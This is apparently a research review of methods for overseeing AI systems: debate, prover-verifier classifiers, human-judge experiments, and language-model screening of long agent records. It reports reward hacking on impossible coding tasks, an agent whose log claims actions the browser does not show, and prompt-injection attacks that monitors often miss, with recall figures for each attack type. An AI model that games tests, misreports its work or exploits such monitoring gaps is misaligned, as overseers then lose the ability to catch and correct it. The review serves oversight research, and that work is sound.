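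Suppose each output's score is the system's true quality plus normally distributed noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best of ten outputs then scores 1.54 points above the true quality on average, but its score has a standard deviation of only 0.59. A reviewer who knows that the output is the best of ten can subtract 1.54 and get a more precise estimate than one random output would give.

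With exponential noise, most scores lie near the minimum and a few lie far above it. The score of the best of ten outputs has a standard deviation of 1.24, compared with 1 for a random output, so selection makes the evidence worse.

The difference comes from the top end of the distribution. Very high scores are rare under normal noise, so the best scores from different batches tend to be close together, while under exponential noise the best scores remain widely spread. The Gumbel distribution is the boundary between the two cases. Under Gumbel noise, choosing the best of k outputs shifts the distribution of scores up by log k without otherwise changing it.

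The reviewer can infer the true quality almost exactly from the best score in a very large batch if the noise is normal, but remains uncertain if the noise is exponential, however large the batch.

Di Tillio and colleagues also show that selection by an advocate and selection by a critic can't both be harmful when the reviewer sees one score of this kind. Suppose someone draws two outputs and tosses a coin to decide whether to show the better or the worse one. If the reviewer doesn't know which it is, this is the same as seeing one random output. Telling the reviewer which it is can't make the evidence less informative, but it would if the better output and the worse output were both less informative than a random one.

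All this depends on the reviewer correctly guessing how many outputs the advocate looked at. If the reviewer assumes ten and the real number is 50, the best score is on average 2.25 above the true quality, but the reviewer corrects for only 1.54 and so overestimates the quality by 0.71. A reviewer who assumes the output was chosen at random overestimates it by the full 2.25. A developer can easily generate outputs and discard them, so an outside reviewer may have no good way to know the number.

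One response is to let the advocate submit as many examples as it likes and to treat anything missing as bad. In theory, the advocate then discloses everything, because the reviewer would assume that a missing average output was something worse. But the reviewer must then read every example. Di Tillio and colleagues find that a reviewer can sometimes do better by agreeing to read only one. The advocate then has a reason to use its own resources to generate a large batch and submit the best output, which is very informative when the noise is normally distributed.

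### Two choosers with opposite interests

A reviewer who doesn't know what an advocate left out can ask an opponent to find it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes using this idea to supervise systems that know more than their human judges. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A person decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors.

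The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If one system recommends Bali for a holiday, the other can point out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the first can reply that an express service takes two weeks. The person hears only the points in dispute and doesn't need a list of every argument about every destination.

Irving and colleagues use a dispute about how many prime numbers there are below some limit to illustrate how little a reviewer needs to check. The same procedure could settle a dispute about a system's failures. Suppose a system claims that 100 of its 10,000 outputs are bad. It must also state how many are in each half of the collection. If the total is false, the count for at least one half is false too, and the opponent points to that half. The system then divides that half in the same way. After at most 14 rounds,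 the dispute is about a single output, and the reviewer reads only that one.

The reviewer has then judged one output and checked some sums. However, the opponent must identify the wrong count at every step, so it must have judged the outputs correctly itself. If it has the same blind spots as the system, the false total will go undetected. The reviewer must also judge the final output correctly, because the verdict depends on it.

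Irving and colleagues state the general result in terms of complexity theory. A judge limited to quick (polynomial-time) calculations can settle problems in the class NP by checking one system's answers. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class thought to be much larger than NP. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy, since neither people nor trained systems perform perfectly.

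### Revealing a few pixels to a weak judge

Irving and colleagues tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that had learned to recognise digits from a few pixels. Two players saw the whole picture and took turns revealing one pixel at a time to the judge, until it had seen four or six. One player argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The players chose which pixels the judge saw but could not change their values.

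The table shows how often the judge reached the correct answer. In one version of the game, the dishonest player had to commit to one wrong digit at the start. In the other, that player won if the judge chose any wrong digit.

| Pixels revealed | Random pixels | Debate without commitment | Debate with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The comparison with random pixels is fairest for debate without commitment, because the judge chose among all ten digits in both cases. With commitment, the judge chose between only two digits, so a guess would have been right half the time. But the scoring in that version was hard on the honest player, because the experiment tried all nine wrong digits for each picture and counted a loss if the judge accepted any of them.

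The successful lies were mostly about 8s and 9s. The best evidence that a picture does not show an 8 would be a blank spot where an 8 has a line, but honest players could not show one because players could reveal only pixels that were part of the written digit. A debate about an AI system would have the same weakness if the rules let the debaters show what the system did but not what it failed to do.

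The players found their moves by searching through possible games with full access to the judge, so this tested nearly ideal play. Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could debate whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. Each debater could describe the picture freely but reveal only one pixel. The honest player usually won in informal games, but Irving and colleagues did not run a formal experiment.

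### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

In *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) built two opposing selectors into a classifier and proved how informative the selected evidence must be. The classifier, Arthur, receives a small piece of the input, such as a few pixels. Merlin selects pieces that should lead Arthur to the correct class, while Morgana selects pieces that should lead it to the wrong one. Arthur isn't given the selector's identity and may answer "Don't know!"

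Without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur could develop a private code. Suppose sea and sky appear equally often in pictures of boats and islands. If Merlin always sends sea for boats and sky for islands, Arthur classifies every picture correctly, but a person can't learn from the sea why a picture shows a boat. Morgana makes this code unreliable because she can send sky from a picture of a boat. Arthur must then learn to answer "Don't know!" to both sea and sky, and Merlin must find something that appears only in pictures of boats.

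The guarantee concerns *precision*. For a piece that Merlin sends, this is the probability that another input containing the same piece belongs to the same class. Let ε_c be Arthur's error rate on Merlin's pieces and ε_s the rate at which Morgana fools Arthur, each measured on the class where it is higher. Then the average precision is at least

1 − ε_c − (κ · ε_s / α) / (1 − ε_c + κ · ε_s / (α · B))

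B is the size of the larger class divided by the size of the smaller one, α compares Morgana's success at finding convincing pieces with Merlin's, and κ describes an awkward pattern in the data. If both error rates are 5% and B, α and κ are all 1, precision is at least 90%. If Morgana is only half as successful as Merlin (α = 0.5), the guaranteed minimum falls to 85%. If α stays at 1 but κ is 6, it falls to 71%.

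The number κ is large when some features are spread over many inputs in one class but packed into a few in the other. Suppose one class has six pictures with a different fish in each, and one picture with six different fruits. The other class has six pictures with a different one of those fruits in each, and one picture with all six fish. Merlin can send a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, which works for 12 of the 14 pictures. Yet every fish appears once in each class, so each fish has a precision of only 50%. Low error rates alone therefore don't prove that the evidence is informative.

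Wäldchen and colleagues say they cannot yet confirm that κ is small for a real dataset. They suspect that Merlin would have trouble finding such a pattern even if one existed. The proof also covers only two-class problems where every input has one definite class.

In tests on pairs of handwritten digits, the measured precision always exceeded the guaranteed minimum. The two were close when Merlin could send many pixels, but the guarantee was much weaker when Merlin could send very few.

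Another test used census data and a classifier trained to accept only men, and penalized Merlin for revealing a person's sex. When the researchers ignored Morgana, the classifier discriminated and Merlin's evidence concealed the reason. When they required that Morgana fool Arthur at most 10% of the time, either Merlin revealed the person's sex or accuracy fell to 45%, close to chance. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that an auditor of hiring software could supply a separate Morgana, provided it is as powerful as the company's Merlin.

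This guarantee applies only to a classifier built this way, so a reviewer can't obtain it by asking an existing system for evidence. The guarantee also doesn't establish that the evidence is a good reason for the decision, since a feature such as marital status can be closely correlated with sex in the data.

Merlin-Arthur classifiers are a type of prover-verifier game, in which a prover supplies evidence and a verifier with less power or information checks it. Wäldchen and colleagues discuss an analysis by Anil and colleagues (2021) of games in which training leads to a verifier that accepts every correct claim and is never fooled. The analysis assumes that such a perfect strategy exists and that training can reach it, but many classification problems have no perfect strategy if the evidence must be short. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) extends the Merlin-Arthur approach from pieces of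 the raw input to encoded concepts, which may be easier for people to interpret than scattered pixels.

### Debates with human judges

Experiments with people have given mixed results. Parrish and colleagues (2022) gave people short arguments and selected passages to help them answer questions about long texts they could not read in full. These short debates did not make people's answers more accurate, according to the review of earlier work in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026).

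Later studies gave the debaters a text that was hidden from the judge and compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that judges did better with debate. Khan and colleagues (2024) let debaters support their arguments with verified quotations from the hidden text, and found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges. Making debaters more persuasive also improved judges' accuracy, but a stronger consultant made judges less accurate because they agreed with it more often.

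When a debater chooses the evidence, verifying its quotations shows that the passages are real, but the opponent still has to find the passages it left out.

Debate is less clearly useful when the judge can see the same material as the debaters. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weak language models as judges and found that debate did not consistently beat asking the judge the question directly.

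Carro and colleagues tested debate in five experiments with 507 people as judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated scientific and technological developments unfamiliar to most people, such as mirror life. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. About half of the judges began with a false general belief about the topic. Each judge chose between two specific statements, read one debate, and chose again.

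Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate. With a single consultant, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change. The debate figures would fit a group of 92 people, 38 of whom were right before the debate and 53 after. That is a clear improvement, but 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than guessing between two answers.

Carro and colleagues also conclude that the benefit carried over to related questions, on which accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. However, their statistical test gave a p-value of 1.0, so this rise could easily be due to chance. Combining several judges through weighted voting gave the best result with people, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

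Language models were less reliable replacements for human judges. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not statistically significant.

Debate may also become less effective as the system under review becomes more capable. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study by Engels and colleagues (2025) that compared several oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system, but success rates fell in every game as the system became stronger.

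### People who already know the model's answer

The consultants in most of these experiments argued for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agreed with them would be right only half the time. Real systems are usually right much more often, and reviewers know this. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this more realistic case in two studies. They told participants that the model was usually but not always correct. In both studies its answers were right 75% of the time, so a person who accepted every answer would score 75%.

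The questions each had two possible answers and covered contract law, evidence law, medicine, and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Few participants were likely to know the answers already.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions, then discussed them with a language model and answered again. Half also read model-written arguments for both answers before the discussion. In the second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each question, they saw the model's answer and reasoning, then researched it online for about 20 minutes without using other AI systems. Half also received research questions that the model had written to help people check its answer.

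| Study | What people had | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Discussion with the model | 69% |
| 1 | Arguments for both answers, then discussion | 73% |
| 2 | The model's answer and online research | 74% |
| 2 | The model's answer, research questions and online research | 73% |
| 2 | Online research only (10 people) | 73% |

Neither form of help significantly improved performance overall, and no group beat the 75% that people could have scored by accepting every answer. In the first study, participants as a whole scored 71%, significantly worse than the model.

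When the model was wrong, people who had read the arguments for both answers did judge more accurately than people who had not. They also moved less towards the model's answer in general. This could help a reviewer who is looking for errors, but the accuracy result came from an analysis that Recchia and colleagues had not planned in advance, so it needs a separate test.

Each participant in the first study had one question on which the model's original answer was wrong, for a total of 192 cases. In 72 of them, the person still reached the correct answer. Recchia and colleagues read these 72 conversations and found that in 20, the model had switched to supporting the correct answer. In 40, people had got the model to contradict itself, pieced together what it told them, or both. This strategy works only on a model that contradicts itself when it is wrong, and a more capable model may give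 wrong answers without contradicting itself.

In the second study, people became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. This also happened in the second wave, which paid a $15 bonus per correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports what one already believes. Confirming any of the model's claims may have made people more confident in its conclusion, even if the claim had no bearing on which answer was right.

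For example, in one of the Lojban questions, both possible translations began with the same words for "At the funeral, I" and differed only in the verb, which meant "cry" in one and "scream" in the other. The model's explanation was correct that both openings matched the English. One of its research questions was then about the translation of that opening, although checking it could not help people choose between the answers. Experts judged that only about 40% of the model's research questions were likely to help a non-expert find the correct answer.

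The research questions may even have lowered people's scores. In the first wave of 67 people, those who received the questions scored 72% and those who did not scored 74%, a small but significant difference. The difference disappeared in the second wave, which had different instructions as well as the bonus. Unlike the arguments for both answers, the research questions did not make people significantly more accurate when the model was wrong.

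The scores of the ten people who worked without AI varied much more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the model's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that the model's answers lowered the best researchers' scores, but the result is a reason to test whether reviewers do better if they form their own view before seeing the model's answers.

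Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people working with a model did better than either the model or people alone. On questions of factual knowledge, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. The advantage may have come largely from people who gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. That strategy becomes less useful as models learn more of what people know, and it does not involve checking the model's evidence.

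Training a system on the approval of hurried raters can make its wrong answers more convincing, so later systems may be harder to check than the ones in these experiments. As of 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which any oversight method had helped human judges more than just showing them a leading model's own answer and its argument for it. Carro and colleagues' experiment did not make this comparison, because they assigned their consultant to each side in turn instead of having it argue for its own answer.

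## Can language models pick out what people should read in long agent records?

A *screening model* is a language model that reads records before the reviewer does and marks the parts worth reading. Unlike an advocate, it doesn't argue for a side. It can still miss things, and the reviewer usually doesn't read what it left unmarked.

### How much there is to read

*SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,243 failed runs of search agents, which answer hard questions by searching the web and reading pages. The runs averaged 73.1 messages and 65,100 tokens (about 49,000 English words). At 250 words a minute, a person would need more than three hours to read an average run and about two working years to read them all.

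Most of this text comes from web pages and search results, which make up about 49,100 tokens of the average run. The agent's reasoning makes up only 15,300. A reviewer could read the reasoning alone in about 45 minutes, but couldn't tell from it whether the pages supported the agent's conclusions.

People who label agent records work faster than this, but still too slowly to read everything. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) reports that experts spent about 85 hours labelling the 184 failure logs in an earlier collection called Who&When, or about 28 minutes per log. Those logs averaged 22 messages. At the same rate per message, a 73-message run would take about an hour and a half.

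Careful checking also takes many small judgements. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026), two annotators checked the same 20 runs of agents that write research reports. They judged about 8,800 items (about 440 per run), such as single claims or actions. Their agreement before discussion was 0.83 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People can therefore do this work consistently, but 20 runs is a small sample of what such agents produce.

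### The steps of a screening review

A screening review starts with a definition of the behaviour to look for. The screening model then reads every record and marks relevant passages, with a reason for each. A person checks the marked passages against the source, and someone also checks the unmarked records for passages the model missed.

Liu, He and colleagues (2026) followed most of these steps in *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents*. They studied agents trained on records produced with the help of written guidance, called a skill. After training, the agents worked without the guidance, but some still referred to it.

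The definition was narrow, counting a sentence only if it referred to a source that the agent could not see. For example, "According to the provided guide, I should open the container" counts when there is no guide, but "I should open the container" does not, and neither does a wrong action. With a vaguer definition, such as "the agent was misleading", the screening model might apply different standards from one record to the next, and the reviewer might not notice.

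The screening model read each record in two independent calls, and a third call settled any disagreement. People checked a sample of 260 positive findings and agreed with 255 (98%). To look for misses, a different model read 1,245 records in which the first had found nothing. People judged the cases where the two models disagreed and confirmed five misses.

Screening by a language model costs much less than human reading, but the cost is not negligible. Liu and colleagues put the cost of screening 2,281 records from one set of puzzles at about $1,200, or 53 cents per record. If people needed 28 minutes per record, as in Who&When, reading the same records would take them more than 1,000 hours.

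To reduce the cost further, they trained a simple classifier on the screening model's labels. One of its clues is how much the guidance helps to predict each token y of a sentence:

Δ = log q(y | with the guidance) − log q(y | without it)

where q is the probability that the original agent model gives to the token. A phrase such as "according to the skill" is much easier to predict when the skill is visible. However, the guidance also makes sensible plans easier to predict, so the classifier combines this clue with the model's internal representation of what the sentence means. With the classifier, the cost of finding and rewriting the sentences fell from about $1,378 to $165. The method requires access to the model's internals, and the classifier may learn the screening model's mistakes along with its correct labels.

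Checking a passage against the source means looking at what happened as well as what the agent wrote about it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people use an agent that operates a web browser. When one participant was ordering food, the agent wrote in its log that it had added three items to the cart. The participant believed it, but the browser showed only two. A screening model that read only the log would have had no basis for marking this passage.

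### Why checking the marked passages is not enough

*Precision* is the share of marked records that contain the behaviour. *Recall* is the share of records with the behaviour that the screening model marked. A person who checks only the marked records can measure precision but not recall.

Suppose 200 of 10,000 agent records contain the behaviour. The screening model marks 150 records, and 135 of those contain it. Precision is 135/150, or 90%, and recall is 135/200, or 67.5%. Now suppose that 2,000 records contain the behaviour and the model marks the same 150. Precision is still 90%, but recall is below 7%, and a reviewer who sees only the marked records can't tell the two cases apart.

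To measure recall, someone must read unmarked records. In the first case, 65 of the 9,850 unmarked records contain the behaviour, or one in 152. A random sample of 100 has a 52% chance of containing none of them. The reviewer would have to read about 450 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Even if none of those 450 contains the behaviour, the reviewer can be 95% confident only that the screening model missed no more than about 65 records, so recall could still be as low as 67%. If the model also scores each record, the reviewer can sample more heavily from those it nearly marked, as long as the estimate corrects for the unequal chances of selection.

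Liu and colleagues used a second model because it costs less than having people review a large sample. But the five misses that people confirmed are a minimum. If the second model catches only half of what the first one misses, there were about ten. If both models misread the same kind of sentence and leave it unmarked, they don't disagree, so no person sees it. A small random sample of records that both models left unmarked would be a useful check, although it would rarely contain a miss if misses are as uncommon as they seem here.

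Recall can also be much worse for one kind of case than for another. Pinjari and Saint-Germain built 12,536 synthetic agent records, some of which contain a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker has planted in material the agent reads. They labelled every step, so they could measure recall exactly. Their baseline was a simple statistical classifier that uses only surface features of the record.

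| Type of attack | Share found |
|---|---|
| Agent serves the attacker until the end | 88.0% |
| Agent acts on the instruction later | 23.1% |
| Agent serves the attacker briefly, then returns to its task | 8.2% |
| All attacks | 55.4% |

A reviewer who read only the records this classifier marked would mostly see agents that had been completely taken over, and might conclude that attacks are always obvious.

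The classifier's precision was about 78%, judging from its published scores, but attacks made up 44% of the collection. If the test had the same mix, the classifier wrongly marked about one harmless record in eight. At the same error rates, among 10,000 records, 100 of them attacks, it would mark about 55 attacks and 1,240 harmless records, a precision of 4%. Precision on a test collection is therefore a poor guide to how much of a reviewer's time false alarms will take in ordinary use, where the behaviour is usually much rarer.

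### Finding the step where a run went wrong

A screening model may also have to find the right passage in a record already known to be bad. Suppose a search agent settles on the wrong person at message 20, without checking a birth date, and gives the wrong answer at message 60. The useful passage is message 20, but the mistake is much easier to see at message 60. Liang and colleagues report that, for this reason, a model that reads a long run only once tends to pick a later step.

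Their method, SearchAuditor, therefore has a model read each run in three ways. First, the model looks for the error directly. Second, it splits the question into its conditions, finds those that the evidence doesn't support, and traces each one back to the decision where the agent assumed it was met. Third, it works forward from the start to find the earliest decision that made the run go wrong.

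Another call to the model compares the three reports with the original messages around each proposed step. It then chooses one step and one cause, and must cite messages in support. It can choose one report's answer over the majority's if the messages support it. A final call suggests what the agent should have done.

Liang and colleagues compared the results with labels from four experts. The table shows the results with GPT-5.5, alongside the best result from any earlier method.

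| What the method got right | Best earlier method | SearchAuditor |
|---|---|---|
| The exact step | 39.0% | 44.9% |
| A step within the range the experts accepted | 51.9% | 58.7% |
| An accepted step, the cause and the repair | 26.6% | 32.3% |

SearchAuditor is the best of these methods, but it marked the wrong step in 41% of runs, so a reviewer would do better to treat the mark as a place to start reading than to read only that step. Reading the final third of each run first would not solve the problem either, because that part contained only 45.9% of the decisive errors.

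The test was also easier than a real review. The model knew that every run had failed, which a reviewer often has to find out. The collection includes only failures that the experts could explain from the record, so the hardest ones are missing. The labels also depend partly on language models, because a model first proposed where the error might be, and one expert then confirmed, corrected or rejected the proposal. If experts accepted plausible proposals too readily, later models would look more accurate than they are.

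Resuming failed runs gives better evidence that the diagnoses are useful. When another model, Kimi-K2.6, resumed its failed runs on one test with SearchAuditor's advice, 17.4% of them succeeded, raising its overall accuracy from 34.0% to 45.1%. Some of these runs might have succeeded on a second attempt without the advice.

### Harmless records that look like failures

Language models can also be wrong about the records they mark. The collection by Pinjari and Saint-Germain includes 1,500 records of legitimate work that resembles an attack, and another 1,500 in which the agent saw a planted instruction and refused to follow it. A screening model has to distinguish both kinds from successful attacks. Pinjari and Saint-Germain used a language model to check the labels, then checked 1,200 records by hand and found that the model had misjudged the harmless look-alikes. They call it an unreliable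 verifier of security labels.

One false alarm of this kind can take a reviewer longer to dismiss than several real attacks take to confirm. The look-alike comes with a suspicious passage and a reason that sounds convincing, and the reviewer may need to read much of the record to see that the user had asked for exactly what the agent did.

### When a model also produces the records

The methods so far choose from existing records. Anthropic's Petri instead uses a model, the auditor, to create situations in which the system under review has to act. The auditor plays the user and the tools, and the system responds over many turns. A third model, the judge, then scores the transcript for the behaviour of interest. A person can read the transcripts with the highest scores.

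What the person reads therefore depends on what the auditor tried. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this varies with the information the auditor receives. It used four pairings of auditor and target, and ran about 20 audits for each pairing in each condition. One of the behaviours was reward hacking, which here meant using an unintended workaround to complete an impossible coding task. Three judge models scored each transcript from 1 to 10.

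When the auditor could draw on a real codebase to make its scenarios more realistic, the average score for reward hacking fell from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pairing and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another. In the other two pairings, scores were already near the minimum. In another condition, the auditor could read transcripts of the target's earlier behaviour on a related test, and scores rose in all four pairings, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1.

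The auditor had received a short summary of the related test along with the transcripts. When Slater and colleagues supplied only the summary, most of the increase remained, so the auditor had apparently learned mainly what kind of situation to set up, rather than the target's weaknesses. The increase disappeared when they described the same behaviour differently.

Neither kind of information had a consistent effect on two other behaviours, following harmful instructions and giving in to a user's bad suggestion. Part of the first comparison could not be run because one auditor model's provider refused its requests as a possible cybersecurity risk, but only when the auditor had no codebase. A safety filter on the auditor can therefore determine which transcripts are available for people to read.

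If a person reads a Petri transcript and confirms that the system cheated, that shows the system can cheat in that situation. The average score is a much weaker guide to how often the system would cheat in ordinary use, since adding a paragraph of briefing can triple the score. To compare two systems fairly, the auditor and briefing must at least be the same for both. Even that may not be enough, because the effect of the briefing differed between pairings of auditor and system.

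### What people do with the marked passages

Marked passages clearly help people review some kinds of document. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for courts that review debt claims when the defendant has not responded. Case files average about 55 pages, and court attorneys in Los Angeles have about four minutes for each. For every legal requirement, the assistant recommends a finding and highlights the supporting quotations or tables in the original file.

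In an experiment with 66 law students, those with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. The gains were largest for requirements that took a lot of searching, where errors fell by up to 62% and time by up to 34%. The students had more time and resources than court staff, so the experiment does not show what would happen at four minutes per case.

Highlights may help more than summaries. Worledge and colleagues cite an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues (2024) in which 206 law students worked with legal complaints. AI highlighting reduced their time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality.

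These experiments tested whether an assistant helped people review documents, not whether it helped them judge an AI system. The students had to decide whether a creditor's file met fixed legal requirements. The assistant had not written that file, whereas in an agent's record the system under review wrote the account of what it did.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues at Microsoft tested a similar idea on agent records. In a first study with 12 people, they compared three ways of summarising an agent's run. A flowchart of the agent's steps did worst, with people recognising 39% of wrong answers, compared with 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's approach seemed sensible (one wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite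 reasonable"), but a sensible approach is poor evidence that the agent carried it out correctly.

For the final experiment, the researchers built an interface around the list of requirements. It marked whether the agent had met each requirement and linked each one to highlighted passages and screenshots in the record. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers from an agent running on GPT-5, four with the new interface and four with an ordinary record. Half of the answers were wrong. The table's counts of wrong answers caught are calculated from the published averages.

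| | Ordinary record | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, out of 48 | 35 | 37 |
| Wrong answers caught, out of 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after missing a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught wrong answers faster with the new interface, but they did not catch more. The two extra correct judgements came from right answers that people no longer rejected. The standardised effect was −0.65 on the time taken to catch an error, 0.18 on overall accuracy and 0.85 on confidence when people missed an error. An effect of 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large.

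These estimates are very uncertain because only 12 people took part. The range for the time saved includes zero, and the range for the change in confidence barely excludes it. Participants could use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference in accuracy.

Reviewers may have become more confident because the highlights and marks, which the researchers made by hand, followed the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly treated a requirement as met, the interface showed a green tick. A row of ticks could strengthen a reviewer's belief in a wrong answer, much as confirmation bias did when people researched a model's answers online. A screening model that checked the requirements independently might avoid some of these false ticks, but the experiment didn't test one.

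Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) used a model to mark failures in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* They asked 71 students to find faults in a shopping assistant, for 12 minutes with AI help and 12 minutes without. One model suggested what to try. A second, the Detector, read the finished conversation and marked failures by type and severity. A third drafted the report, and the student made the final decision.

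With this help, the students' average success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2% of attempts. But the Detector marked a failure in 275 of the 310 turns, and only 51 attempts succeeded, so successful attempts can account for at most 19% of the marked turns. Some of the other marked turns may have contained failures the students weren't trying to cause. Even so, a screening model that marks 89% of turns saves a reviewer little reading.

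The students usually accepted the models' work. Their choice of failure type matched the Detector's in 96% of the marked turns, and their severity rating matched in 81%. They submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unchanged. The Detector may often have been right, so this agreement does not show that the students had stopped judging for themselves. But one student said the Detector "wanted to over report", and another admitted spending little time thinking about the reports written with AI.

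The students also rated 43% of turns as high or critical in severity with AI help, compared with 14% without. The Detector may not be the only cause, because the assisted condition included all three models. Still, the system would look more dangerous to someone who later read the reports, partly because a model had suggested the ratings. If students had recorded their own judgement before seeing the Detector's, the researchers could have measured how often the two independently agreed.

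### Does a model choose better than a simple rule?

A screening model should also choose examples better than a cheaper method does. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan, 2026) makes this comparison on a collection of 26.5 million Slovak web pages intended for training language models. The collection poses the same problem as a system under review, because it is far too large to read and nobody knows in advance what is wrong with it.

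An agent could read up to 300 pages, and running statistics on the whole collection did not count toward that limit. Its instructions did not name any kind of defect. For each problem it found, it had to write a filter to pick out the affected pages. In three runs, it produced seven different filters. The largest problem was a group of machine-generated sites with 1.4 million pages, or 5.3% of the collection.

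A native speaker then judged pages from each filter, mixed with pages drawn at random from the whole collection, without knowing where each page came from. The speaker found 8% of the random pages defective. For six of the filters, the share was between 53% and 100%. The seventh filter was supposed to find machine-translated sites, but only 7% of its pages were defective, about the same as for the random pages. The agent had described this problem as systematically as the others, so the filter's failure showed up only in the blind check.

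For comparison, the same language model read 300 pages chosen by each of four fixed rules and proposed filters. The table shows how many filters passed the check, which required at least half of the judged pages to be defective.

| How the pages were chosen | Pages read | Filters that passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 300 | 2 | $1.22 |
| Low confidence that the page is Slovak | 300 | 4 | $1.03 |
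| Language detectors disagree | 300 | 2 | $1.16 |
| Many near-copies | 300 | 2 | $1.06 |
| By the agent, first run | 197 | 2 | $2.21 |
| By the agent, second run | 180 | 3 | $2.84 |
| By the agent, third run | 173 | 3 | $2.45 |

More filters passed with the best fixed rule than in any run of the agent, at less than half the cost. However, two of its four filters picked out the same kind of problem, so it revealed three distinct problems, as many as the agent's second and third runs. Random pages were enough to reveal the largest problem, because 300 of them contain about 16 from the machine-generated sites. The agent read fewer pages but could read them in full, while the model in the other conditions saw only the first 400 characters of each.

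The counts are small, with 12 to 21 labelled pages for each of the agent's filters, and one person judged all 255 labelled pages. The check measured only precision, so nobody knows how many defective pages there were that none of the filters caught.

Unlike the fixed rules, the agent measured how common each problem was across the whole collection and explained why earlier cleaning had missed it. Its filters use information already stored with each page, so a computer can apply them to all 26.5 million pages in under a second, without a language model. The same approach could work for agent records when the behaviour leaves a fixed trace, such as a command that deletes a database. It would work less well for behaviour that agents express in many ways, such as the refusals that Dubois and colleagues could not find reliably by searching for keywords.
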